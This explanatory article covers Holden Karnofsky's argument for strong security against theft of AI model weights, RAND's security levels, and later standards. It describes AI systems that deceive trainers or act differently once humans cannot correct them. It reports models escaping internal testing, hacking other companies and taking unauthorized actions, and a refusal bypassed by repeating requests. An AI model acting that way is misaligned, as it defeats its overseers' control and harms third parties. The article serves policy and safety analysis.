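# Holden Karnofsky's case for "strong security" against the theft of AI systems

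## What Karnofsky meant by strong security and where it stood in his plan

"Strong security" is Holden Karnofsky's term for protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from theft well beyond what commercial incentives call for. Karnofsky, an American philanthropist who moved into AI safety, listed it in early 2023 among four things that could make the arrival of very powerful AI go well. He had in mind protection that might hold even against a government's spies. He set no exact threshold, but RAND, a research organisation, later supplied a scale for setting one. Karnofsky made his original argument in posts and interviews in 2022 and 2023, and shifted his emphasis in 2025 and 2026.

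In 2007 Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save lives at the lowest cost. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and ran it as chief executive and then co-chief executive. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015. He sat on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that he joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic in January 2025. His work there includes the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules on which precautions its models require as they grow more capable.

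He had disclosed the marriage long before he took the job. In footnotes to two February 2023 posts, *Jobs that can help with the most important century* and *What AI companies can do today to help*, he listed his wife's position at Anthropic, her earlier job at OpenAI and her shares in both. In a July 2023 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that Open Philanthropy funds, he told listeners not to trust any recommendation of his about which AI company to join (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). The conflict of interest directly affects one of his four proposals, that a careful AI company should succeed. It affects his case for security less, although a company that already spends heavily on security would gain from a rule that made its rivals do the same.

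Karnofsky published most of the posts on his blog, Cold Takes, where he had already argued at length that this century may be the most important humanity will ever have. In the posts he takes that thesis for granted. It rests on a hypothetical kind of AI he calls PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), which could do essentially everything humans do to advance science and technology. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build PASTA this century, and gave it a more than 10 percent chance of arriving within about 15 years. Science might then advance by the equivalent of centuries in a matter of months. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein said the analysis was practical even where it led to very strange places, which he attributed to Karnofsky giving away real money. The security posts are practical in the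 same way, and are mostly about what particular people should do if the thesis is right.

### Weights, secrets and a race through a minefield

Developers train a modern AI system by a long process of trial and error on a great many computer chips. This produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Karnofsky told readers to think of the weights as something like source code, though he noted that the code used for training may be simple and worth little by itself. Training is expensive, but someone who has the weights needs little else besides computing power to run a copy of the system cheaply, without repeating the training.

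Thieves can also target a developer's algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a leading model. They can take these without touching any weights, and a departing engineer may carry some of them in memory. Karnofsky's posts are mainly about weights. He occasionally mentioned information about training as a second target, but did not work out how to protect it.

Karnofsky worried about theft because he thought the systems themselves might be dangerous. He expected trial-and-error training to make them misaligned by default, with aims their developers did not intend, because trainers make mistakes. For example, when trainers are wrong about a question, they reward the system for giving the wrong answer, and so train it to deceive them. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a system that behaves well while humans can correct it may behave differently once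 they cannot. He named this difficulty after King Lear, who had to judge his daughters before he gave them his power.

Karnofsky used the term "deployment problem" for the dilemma facing a company close to building transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If the company rushes, it may release a misaligned system and cause a global catastrophe, but if it waits, someone less careful may release one first. In December 2022 he compared the problem to a race through a minefield, where each runner wants to be in front but anyone who runs too fast can set off a mine big enough to endanger them all.

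Karnofsky divided the companies and governments in the AI race into cautious actors, who take misalignment very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. He hoped that at any given time the cautious actors together would have the power to contain the others, either by stopping them from releasing misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from doing catastrophic damage. Containment would probably require powerful AI, so the cautious actors would have to build it themselves, get ahead and stay ahead. Karnofsky thought the situation would be nerve-racking even if a safe system took only about 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one, because so many actors might skip the extra effort. Security matters because the cautious actors' lead would consist largely of a file that a thief could copy.

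### From a sub-point to a heading of its own

Strong security became a higher priority for Karnofsky over about half a year. The idea began in a thought experiment in an August 2022 post, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* Karnofsky (2022) imagined an AI company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. The post covered how Magma might make its own system safe, while a companion post dealt with everyone else.

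In the companion post, Karnofsky gave Magma four priorities for the period before it has a system both powerful and safe. It should work on alignment, make deals with other companies to reduce the pressure to race, produce evidence and techniques that any developer could use, and maintain its internal security. Security was meant to keep incautious outsiders from stealing the weights or information about the training process, and to contain Magma's own unfinished systems, which might be misaligned and might exploit flaws in the company's software. The 2023 posts largely leave out containment and discuss theft by people or states. Karnofsky also imagined an international agency that would monitor AI projects and, among other tasks, check that companies with powerful systems kept good security. He closed with a list of abilities that real AI companies should already be building, including extremely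 strong information security, which he thought should probably involve paying skilled people to attack the company's defences.

The minefield post of December 2022 dropped the fictional company and set out six kinds of action for cautious actors:

- alignment
- threat assessment, which means measuring and demonstrating how dangerous AI systems are
- avoiding races
- selective information sharing
- global monitoring of dangerous projects
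- defensive deployment, which means putting safe systems to work against the harm that unsafe ones might do

Security appears there as a part of the fourth. The question that organises the passage is who should know what.

Karnofsky wanted to spread some knowledge as widely as possible, namely the case that AI is dangerous and any technique that makes it safer. He wanted developers to show other information only to chosen parties. His main example was a demonstration of how powerful and dangerous a system might be, which could persuade a careful government to act but could also lead a careless rival to race harder or show it which abilities to aim for. He wanted the weights kept from everyone outside the company, along with any code that would let a hacker deploy a dangerous system. He admitted that these categories overlap, since the same finding may show that a system is dangerous, help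 to make it safer and help a competitor to build it. He expected many hard judgement calls, so he wanted companies to start practising, with some internal process for deciding what to publish rather than a rule of publishing everything or nothing. He expected the first attempts to be clumsy.

Developers can choose to share selectively in this way, but they need security to enforce that choice against anyone determined to steal the material. Karnofsky had already recognized in December that selective sharing and security differ in cost. An ordinary business needs reasonable protection from hackers, but it does not usually need to withstand a well-funded state attempt to steal its intellectual property, so it has little commercial reason to build defenses that strong.

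In the post on jobs, published on 10 February 2023, Karnofsky had four headings instead of six, and one of them was "strong security". He kept most of the older items in the new list. Threat assessment was now grouped with alignment research, global monitoring became "standards and monitoring", and defensive deployment and deals between companies became things that a careful AI project might do. Security was the only item to move up from a sub-point to a heading. Selective sharing lost its heading, but he still recommended it. Ten days later, in the post on AI companies, he asked companies to set up processes for deciding whether to publish a breakthrough. He was also cool towards releasing models openly for anyone to use. He thought this could add to the hype and make safety standards harder to enforce, and he did not want universal access to systems that might one day be more powerful than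 nuclear weapons.

### How security served the other three interventions

Alignment research, the first of the four, is the search for ways to build powerful systems that have no unintended aims. Standards and monitoring would hold every potentially dangerous project to agreed safety tests, first through companies' voluntary commitments and later through regulation and treaties. A successful, careful AI project is a company that stays among the leaders while using its money, influence and best models to reduce risk. Strong security is meant to counter the threat, described in the jobs post, that someone could "steal major components of an AI system and deploy it incautiously".

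Karnofsky came to call the set a playbook. He told Wiblin that none of the four has to be perfect to be useful, and that a little more of any of them improves the odds a little. All four would also help with dangers other than misalignment, such as the use of AI to develop weapons. Security also plays a part in each of the other three.

Better security would help alignment researchers get the time and the access to models that they need. Cautious developers have time for this research only while their systems are ahead of everyone else's, and a theft can wipe out that lead overnight. Karnofsky also worried that good alignment work would at some point be possible only with the most advanced models, which companies would hold exclusively and hesitate to show to outsiders for fear of leaks. He suggested an independent organisation that would vet safety researchers and help them with their own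 security practices, so that companies could let them in with less risk.

Strong security and standards support each other. A standard could require strong security before a company builds or deploys a dangerous system, and Karnofsky argued in the interview that a monitoring regime could make theft riskier. A regime that forbids anyone to train a dangerous system can also forbid anyone to steal one, watch for breaches and punish the thief. He pointed out that a model has one level of security if a state can steal it and another if the state can do so without risk of getting caught, and a company's own defences account for only part of the difference.

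The careful AI project depends on security more than any other intervention in Karnofsky's plan, though he did not quite put it that way. It is valuable in his plan because of how it would use its lead. It might use the first very powerful systems to work out how to make later ones safe, whereas a less careful company would use them to keep racing. The careful project has to spend enormous sums at the frontier to be useful, and if its security is poor, thieves can take what that money paid for. Karnofsky acknowledged that this intervention has other dangers. A company that builds frontier models can do great harm, and he said in the interview that he was not calling on people to start one.

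### What he asked of companies, governments and job seekers

Karnofsky asked AI companies to give security a higher priority than normal commercial incentives would, and to begin early, because it "could easily take years" to build systems and processes secure enough for very high-stakes AI. He wanted them to hire staff for everyday needs, and also people to experiment with "more exotic setups" that might become necessary as the incentive to steal AI grew. He did not describe these setups. He also wanted managers to decide in advance when extremely costly security measures would be worth taking, and to choose employees and investors with the risk in mind that some of them might leak dangerous information. He considered these requests realistic, and said he could name more than one AI company that had made a serious effort at each of the things he recommended, though he declined to name them.

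In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (February 2023), Karnofsky mostly advised governments to hold back. He wrote that they find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, and that they are too inclined to try to beat other countries to powerful AI. Security was one of the few exceptions. He thought governments are often better than companies at stopping determined and well-resourced thieves, and that they "could help with, and even enforce, strong security at key AI companies".

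By July he had gone further. Asked what the White House should do immediately, he put licences for very large training runs at or near the top of his list. If the licence had only one condition, he wanted it to be about information security, with minimum requirements for anyone training a frontier model. He added that governments should "arguably" already require companies to treat all AI models as top-secret classified information, which would mean draconian measures such as networks with no connection to the outside world. He did not commit himself to that stronger version. He was generally sceptical of early regulation, and said so again in the same conversation, so his willingness to consider it shows how seriously he took the threat.

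The third audience was people choosing a career. In the jobs post he wrote that an extra capable recruit could plausibly do as much good in security as in alignment at the time. He based this on how neglected security was as much as on its importance, and he still called misalignment the biggest single issue. Security was also the easier path, because newcomers could learn from a large community of professionals who work on other things. He saw a use both for research into new methods and for what he called "blocking and tackling", the laborious work of getting companies to do what experts already know they should. In the interview he wondered whether the effective altruism movement, from which much of the concern about AI risk had come, had made a mistake by not pressing the security problem for the previous ten years. He was not sure that the world would be better if it had done so and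 neglected alignment instead.

### Whether companies could simply hire the experts

Karnofsky said the most common objection he heard was that nobody needs to change career to work on security out of concern about AI. People who raised it argued that alignment is a strange new problem and may need unusual people, but security is an established industry, so AI companies can hire the best people in it when the time comes.

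Two of Karnofsky's colleagues at Open Philanthropy, Zabel and Muehlhauser, made a similar argument in 2019, when they urged people concerned about global catastrophes to consider careers in information security. They expected states and others to attack leading AI projects with growing skill. They argued that successful theft would make any race more hasty and make it more likely that a malicious or incautious actor would be the first to deploy transformative AI. They thought recruits who cared about catastrophic risk might focus more on resisting states than an ordinary professional would. They knew hiring was hard, because Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 without success. They estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risks could use between 3 and 15 such people at the time, would more likely than not want over 25 within ten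 years, and might want over 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them intensified.

The first of Karnofsky's two replies to the objection is that good security people are scarce. He called security hiring a "nightmare" and recalled asking a security professional to look out for candidates for Open Philanthropy. The professional laughed at him and said that everyone asked the same thing, and that all the good people already had exciting and very well-paid jobs. In a footnote to the jobs post, Karnofsky wrote that the world has plenty of capable security experts, but most of them do not work on AI, and they are in high demand in the rest of the economy too.

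The second part is lead time. A company can't get great security immediately by hiring a great team, because security depends on culture, working practices and operations that take years to build. AI models are also software, which is much harder to guard than a lump of uranium, and they may become valuable enough for a state to make every effort to steal them. Karnofsky expected the experts to come to AI once the systems were extraordinarily capable, but he feared that by then it might be too late to start.

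The argument from lead time is the better of the two. Open Philanthropy's failed search is weak evidence about AI companies, because Zabel and Muehlhauser attributed the failure partly to circumstances particular to Open Philanthropy. The job fitted no standard profile and promised less prestige in the field than a post at a large technology company, and Open Philanthropy knew too little about security to judge the candidates well. Karnofsky said that AI companies had trouble hiring too, but only as his impression. He also conceded that AI might one day become so important that the companies could hire all the best people. Even then, they would need years to rebuild their systems and habits around the new staff.

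## The argument that theft would undo other precautions

How much that early preparation is worth depends on what a theft would do. Karnofsky touched on this in several posts and gave his fullest answer in the 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris. He argued that a theft could cancel much of what a careful developer had done to make its system safe. He did not set the argument out in steps, but it rests on four premises:

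1. A trained AI system is a file. Whoever copies the file has the system and skips the cost of training it.
2. The thief can train the copy further, and so remove the safeguards the builder put in.
3. The thief may be less cautious than the builder.
4. Cautious actors need a lead over the others, because making a system safe takes time.

A stolen system is more dangerous than the same system in its builder's hands because thieves can copy it, retrain it and use it carelessly. If a rival has the system, the builder also loses its lead and must hurry to build the next one.

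Karnofsky concluded that security helps against almost any danger from AI, even stranger ones such as the mistreatment of digital minds. He did not want a state that "may have very bad values" to be able to steal a system, retrain it and use it however it liked. He wanted people with good values to control more of the most powerful systems and to use them to keep some sort of law and order in the world. His argument is therefore partly about who should hold power, and that part depends heavily on who builds the systems.

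### What a thief gets

Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, gave figures for the first premise in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. He cited estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, excluding talent and infrastructure. Running such a model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A thief might still have to work out the model's exact architecture and would need some expertise, but Nevo called these obstacles "fairly small potatoes".

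The premise is weaker for a thief who needs many copies at once. Karnofsky told Wiblin that AI would not have to be smarter than people to be dangerous, because human-level systems could overwhelm humanity by sheer numbers. A thief without large data centres could not run that many. Some critics add that a small group would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing to do anything catastrophic with a stolen model, and could hardly do so in secret. States have the data centres, so this objection applies mainly to criminals and terrorists. They would still pose some danger, because someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon needs only a few answers from the model.

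For a similar reason, Nevo was not much reassured that a stolen model soon goes out of date. The model's age matters in economic competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But if someone wants to do "something terrible" with the model, it doesn't matter that the developer has a better one a few months later.

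There is good evidence for the second premise, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, is in the same position as a thief. Monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access to the model, so they fail once someone else has the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has an effect after the weights are copied, but someone who has them can often reverse it easily. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models from China in 2026 and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* When one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused some of the hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply without reversing this training, by repeating the request a few times.

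These results concern safeguards against misuse. Nobody can yet run the same test on a powerful system that its builder has successfully aligned, and Karnofsky was guessing when he said that further training could ruin its alignment too. His guess is reasonable, since a thief who retrains a system for their own purposes could damage its alignment without meaning to.

### Careless thieves and careful builders

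Karnofsky offered little support for the third premise beyond observing that some states have bad values. Tests of Chinese models provide a little more. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. These results are weak evidence about thieves, because neither shows whether these developers would steal a model or how seriously they take misalignment.

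The American companies have also had failures. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried it out. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that models from both companies had escaped internal testing and hacked other companies. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026), OpenAI paused some work in August because of the cybersecurity risks, and Anthropic paused some training and evaluations after noticing its agents' unauthorized actions. The pauses are a sign of caution, but the incidents happened at two of the companies whose lead strong security would protect.

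Karnofsky was himself unsure which builders are careful. He told Wiblin that a company has to put some weight on success to matter at all, and that outsiders find it very hard to judge how it weighs success against risk. Wiblin pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had supporters who wanted that company to lead, and that if safety-minded people joined all three, they might only speed everyone up. Karnofsky replied that all three might be better than the alternatives, and that people's choices probably have some connection with the truth. If 60 percent of safety-minded people went to one company, 30 percent to another and 10 percent to a third, he thought the result was still probably good. This does not fully answer Wiblin, because the best company could gain the most recruits while the race as a whole got faster.

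The argument does not need much of the third premise. Even if the thief is as careful as the builder, a theft leaves two teams at the frontier instead of one, and competition gives each less time for precautions. A builder who is not especially careful does weaken Karnofsky's hope that people with good values would hold most of the power. Someone who worries less about misalignment than about a company or government seizing power with AI may prefer several equally strong projects, and so has less reason to fear theft.

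### What a delay is worth

Karnofsky argued that security is "not binary". A state might still be able to steal a system after its developer had greatly improved security, but the theft would cost more, take longer, and carry a greater risk of getting caught. He gave most weight to the delay, because a developer with very powerful AI could do a great deal in a few months and might have a better system by the time of the theft.

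Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival working alone would match each of the builder's models nine months later. The builder's lead is then nine months or the age of the newest model the rival has stolen, whichever is shorter. If the rival steals every model as soon as it exists, the builder has no lead. If each theft takes four months, the lead is four months. If each takes twelve, the lead is nine months, because the rival will have built an equivalent model before the theft succeeds.

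In this example, each of the first nine months of delay adds a month to the builder's lead, and further delay adds nothing. Mediocre security is therefore worth having, and near-perfect security adds little more against this rival. Near-perfect security would still matter against a terrorist group that could never build such a model itself.

Failed attempts help in the same way. Suppose each attempt takes four months and half of them fail, after which the thief starts again. The builder's head start on a given model is then four months half of the time, eight months a quarter of the time and nine months otherwise, which averages a little over six months.

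The example leaves out several things that matter:

- **The thief's computing power.** A rival with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a stolen model, so the builder is further ahead than the number of months suggests.
- **The thief's own research.** A rival may improve a stolen model or use it to speed up its other work, and with enough chips it could overtake the builder. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), wrote that people who merely hold a model's weights can use the model but cannot improve on it. That is true of most people, but not of a state with a large AI industry.
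- **Algorithmic secrets.** A thief who takes these shortens its own lag.
- **What the builder does with its lead.** The months reduce risk only if the builder spends them on safety.

Wiblin said he agreed with Karnofsky about security but raised some objections. One was that the greatest security effort in history might only raise the price of a theft to a billion dollars, which is "peanuts" to a state. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that people may fail at something really hard, perhaps several times, and that the failures might give the builder enough extra months that the theft would not matter.

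His reply works only if security delays the thief as well as making theft more expensive. In the illustration, if the thief spends a billion dollars on a theft that is certain to succeed within a week, the builder has a lead of only one week. Karnofsky conceded that a state might be able to steal any system in a week without getting caught, whatever the builder did, but he doubted it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that neither company can reliably stop a state's hackers. If it relays the report correctly, the companies' security is not yet strong enough to test his view.

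Wiblin also wondered whether modest security improvements would give false comfort. Karnofsky thought that a company with many excellent security people, all telling it that its model was unsafe, would feel less secure than companies did in 2023, when nobody knew how hard their models were to protect. That depends on whether managers listen, but he was right that they would have better information.

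Wiblin suggested that if nobody can secure these models, perhaps the message should be not to train them. Karnofsky answered that this is not much of a plan "unless we get everyone in the world to agree with that forever". That is a fair objection to one company abstaining alone, a subject he returned to in 2026. It is less convincing against a temporary agreement among the few frontier developers to wait until they can protect what they build.

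Wiblin also suggested moving training inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, or whichever organisation has the best security. Karnofsky thought that if the NSA can be secure, a company probably can too, with a lot of effort, by finding out what the agency does differently and copying it. He accepted that companies might have to rebuild everything, and said they would need good security people to find this out and do the rebuilding. He may have underrated the difference between a company and the NSA, because an intelligence agency has legal powers over its staff and secrets that a company cannot simply adopt.

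### How far behind rivals are without theft

Strong security can protect a builder's lead only for as long as rivals need to develop an equivalent model themselves. If they are only a few weeks behind, guarding the weights does little for that lead. In 2026 the best evidence of how far behind rivals were came from open-weight models. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, and the policy analyst Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, found that this openness helps them innovate close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing power. The gap between the best open models and the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how far China is behind the United States.

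Most estimates of the gap fall between four and eight months. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, on an index that combines many tests. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months on hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a newer Chinese model as six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

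All these figures measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The illustration needs an estimate of how long the follower will take to match what the leader has now, because a builder wants to know how long it can expect to keep its present advantage. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both for the summer of 2026. By the first measure, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. But Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April, and on current trends Moonshot and Z.ai would need almost nine months from that date to match it. In November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also wrote that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Nine months is therefore realistic for the illustration, though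 towards the high end.

Rivals make some of their progress by using the leaders' own products. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers commonly do this with their own models, but they can also do it with a competitor's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named those companies and three others in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said that it greatly shortened development. Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) that a spokesperson for China's Ministry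 of Commerce called the charges groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral practice. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the rivals' progress comes from distillation. scaling01 thought that some of it must, but also pointed out that following a leader is easier than leading.

Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's outputs, which it can get by using the product. Karnofsky's posts did not cover this method. To slow it, a developer has to police its customers or keep its best models off the market.

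In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had advanced so far that restricting the strongest closed ones no longer made sense. The joint tests of Kimi K3 a month later count against this. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 real software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models achieved in 20 cases on average. A thief who took the weights of one of those models would close that gap at once. A thief could also take a model before its release. By scaling01's account, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for about six weeks when the company announced it.

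Even a short lead of about six months could be useful. Alexander thought that if the closed models were safe and the open ones dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. AISI similarly argued that the gap gives defenders time to fix their systems before hackers have the same tools without the safeguards. A theft would take away that time, and the defenders might not know.

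### Whether secure weights encourage racing

Some people who worry about AI risk think strong security could make the AI race worse. If a rival can steal the winner's model, the winner will not stay ahead for long, so both sides have less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing. Securing the weights would let the winner keep its lead, which gives both sides more reason to hurry. A company that expected others to copy its work quickly might also invest less in being first.

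Defenders of strong security reply that developers already race for commercial reasons, and that the possibility of theft does little to slow them. They expect governments to lock the models down eventually, so what matters is whether a rival gets a copy before then. In one scenario, with invented numbers, the leader has an AI that can do 90 percent of AI research, and could reach superintelligence in about eight months at full speed. If a rival has stolen that AI, it might get there in as little as five months, so the leader will be afraid to slow down. Without the theft, the rival would first need at least twelve months to build an equivalent, so the leader could count on seventeen months. It could then devote more than half of its computing power to safety and use the time to negotiate.

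In this scenario, theft intensifies the race only if the leader would otherwise have used the extra months that way. A leader that put winning above everything else would keep racing even with better security. How security affects racing therefore depends on how cautious the builder is, though theft does harm even when builder and thief are equally careful.

Secrecy between states raises a related problem, because a government that cannot see into its rival's projects may fear that the rival is far ahead. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each sees a 30 percent chance that the other is far ahead. Each may speed up to be safe, and each will see the other doing so. Some critics of strong security conclude that the major powers would be safer if they had access to each other's models, much as nuclear rivalries are more stable when each side can count the other's warheads.

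Warheads are a poor comparison because a government gains no missiles by counting another country's, whereas stealing a model gives it the model and help in building the next. A state could instead let its rival question a model under supervision without handing over the weights. Each side would then have to find out whether it had been shown the other's best model, and whether the owner had hidden some of the model's abilities. No one can reliably check this yet, though spies might help.

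## How much security is enough, and whether it can be reached

Karnofsky's posts did not give a security test that a company could pass or fail. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), published a little over a year later, set out the scale that came into use. Nevo and five colleagues wrote it and thanked Karnofsky among those who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking.

### Five attackers and five levels

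Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by money, staff and time, and defined a security level (SL) to stop each class. They then listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing those controls, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, the supply chain, and human intelligence (including bribery and extortion).

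The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic defences. If a class scored above 1 on a route, the team put defences against that route into the level matching that class. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but open to states. A company that has only worried about criminals may therefore have no defence against those eight routes.

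*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of the attackers. Each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Staff and time | Budget | Kinds of measure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Standard login protection, access limits, commercial security products |
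| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers, regular staff training, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; insiders have fewer resources but more access | Up to $1 million | Few people with access to weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
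| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The top services' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, trusted suppliers only, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

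Confidential computing, which first appears at SL4, uses special hardware to protect the weights even while a chip is working with them.

SL3 should stop, for example, ten experienced hackers with $800,000 who spend six months trying to steal a model. SL4 should stop most of the ordinary operations of a leading state, which can run more than 100 of them a year. Only SL5 is meant to stop that state if it makes the model one of its few top targets and gives, say, a thousand specialists several years and a billion dollars to steal it. The level a company needs therefore depends on how badly a state wants its model, which the company can only guess.

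RAND says systems at the lower security levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but it is more cautious about the top level, SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces. The experts' scores are also for a single operation, and repeated attempts improve the attackers' chances. If a company has a 90 percent chance of stopping each of ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent.

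The definitions also rate attackers by how many people they have, which has become a problem since 2024. Nevo warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for an American crash programme, that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If ten criminals with good AI agents can do the work of a hundred people, a company that met SL3 in 2024 may need SL4's defences to keep them out.

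### Progress since RAND called SL5 impossible

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Serving customers was a large part of the difficulty, because SL5 calls for weights on a network with no outside connection and AI companies earn money by answering requests over the internet. RAND did not believe that anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

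The experts disagreed much more about the highest security levels than the lowest. Some thought SL3's measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's list of measures for SL5 is a compromise between these views.

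The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* begins with buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare, for much the same reason that Karnofsky wanted companies to start early. Its acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI.

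In the draft, researchers work on a network cut off from the outside world. The weights sit in smaller enclaves inside that network, where only tested and signed code can run. A physical limit on bandwidth slows anything leaving the enclaves, so a thief who had beaten every other defence would still struggle to get the weights out.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledged problems they could not yet solve. Commercial AI chips fell short of their requirements, partly because chip makers do not promise protection against physical attack. Nobody could reliably screen training data for hidden attacks. If long-distance links are too risky even with encryption, companies may have to move large amounts of data between sites on physical media, which could rule out training one model across several data centres. Private background checks may also be inadequate for detecting spies, in which case governments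 would have to help.

By August 2026, RAND had become more hopeful about securing models that are run after training. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for SL5 facilities to run them, which RAND judged could be built with proven technology. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommended them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. On this view, the 2024 verdict no longer holds for a small, closed service, though it may still hold for a public chatbot or for training new models.

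Thiergart and colleagues considered a company close to fully automating AI research. They expected it to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access, so it could keep that model off the internet. Its public chatbot might then be less of an obstacle to strong security.

Strong security would probably still require government help. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible projects by importance. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, ahead of every technical measure. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclosed that it could profit from some of the recommendations. That is a reason to be cautious about their call for more testing and auditing, but there is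 less reason to doubt the ranking of deterrence, which Irregular does not sell.

The American government was still at the drafting stage. In July 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) described gaps in existing guidance and made some basic recommendations. The agenda for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, listed talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

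### Whether companies will pay for it

Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who now runs the research group Palisade, argued in February 2024 that companies would not reach SL5 on their own. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. He thought SL5 might take five years of research and about a third of a company's budget. He expected commercial incentives to get companies to SL3 or perhaps SL4, because a company that spent enough to reach SL5 would fall behind rivals that did not. He still called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety, because it needs no new fundamental science.

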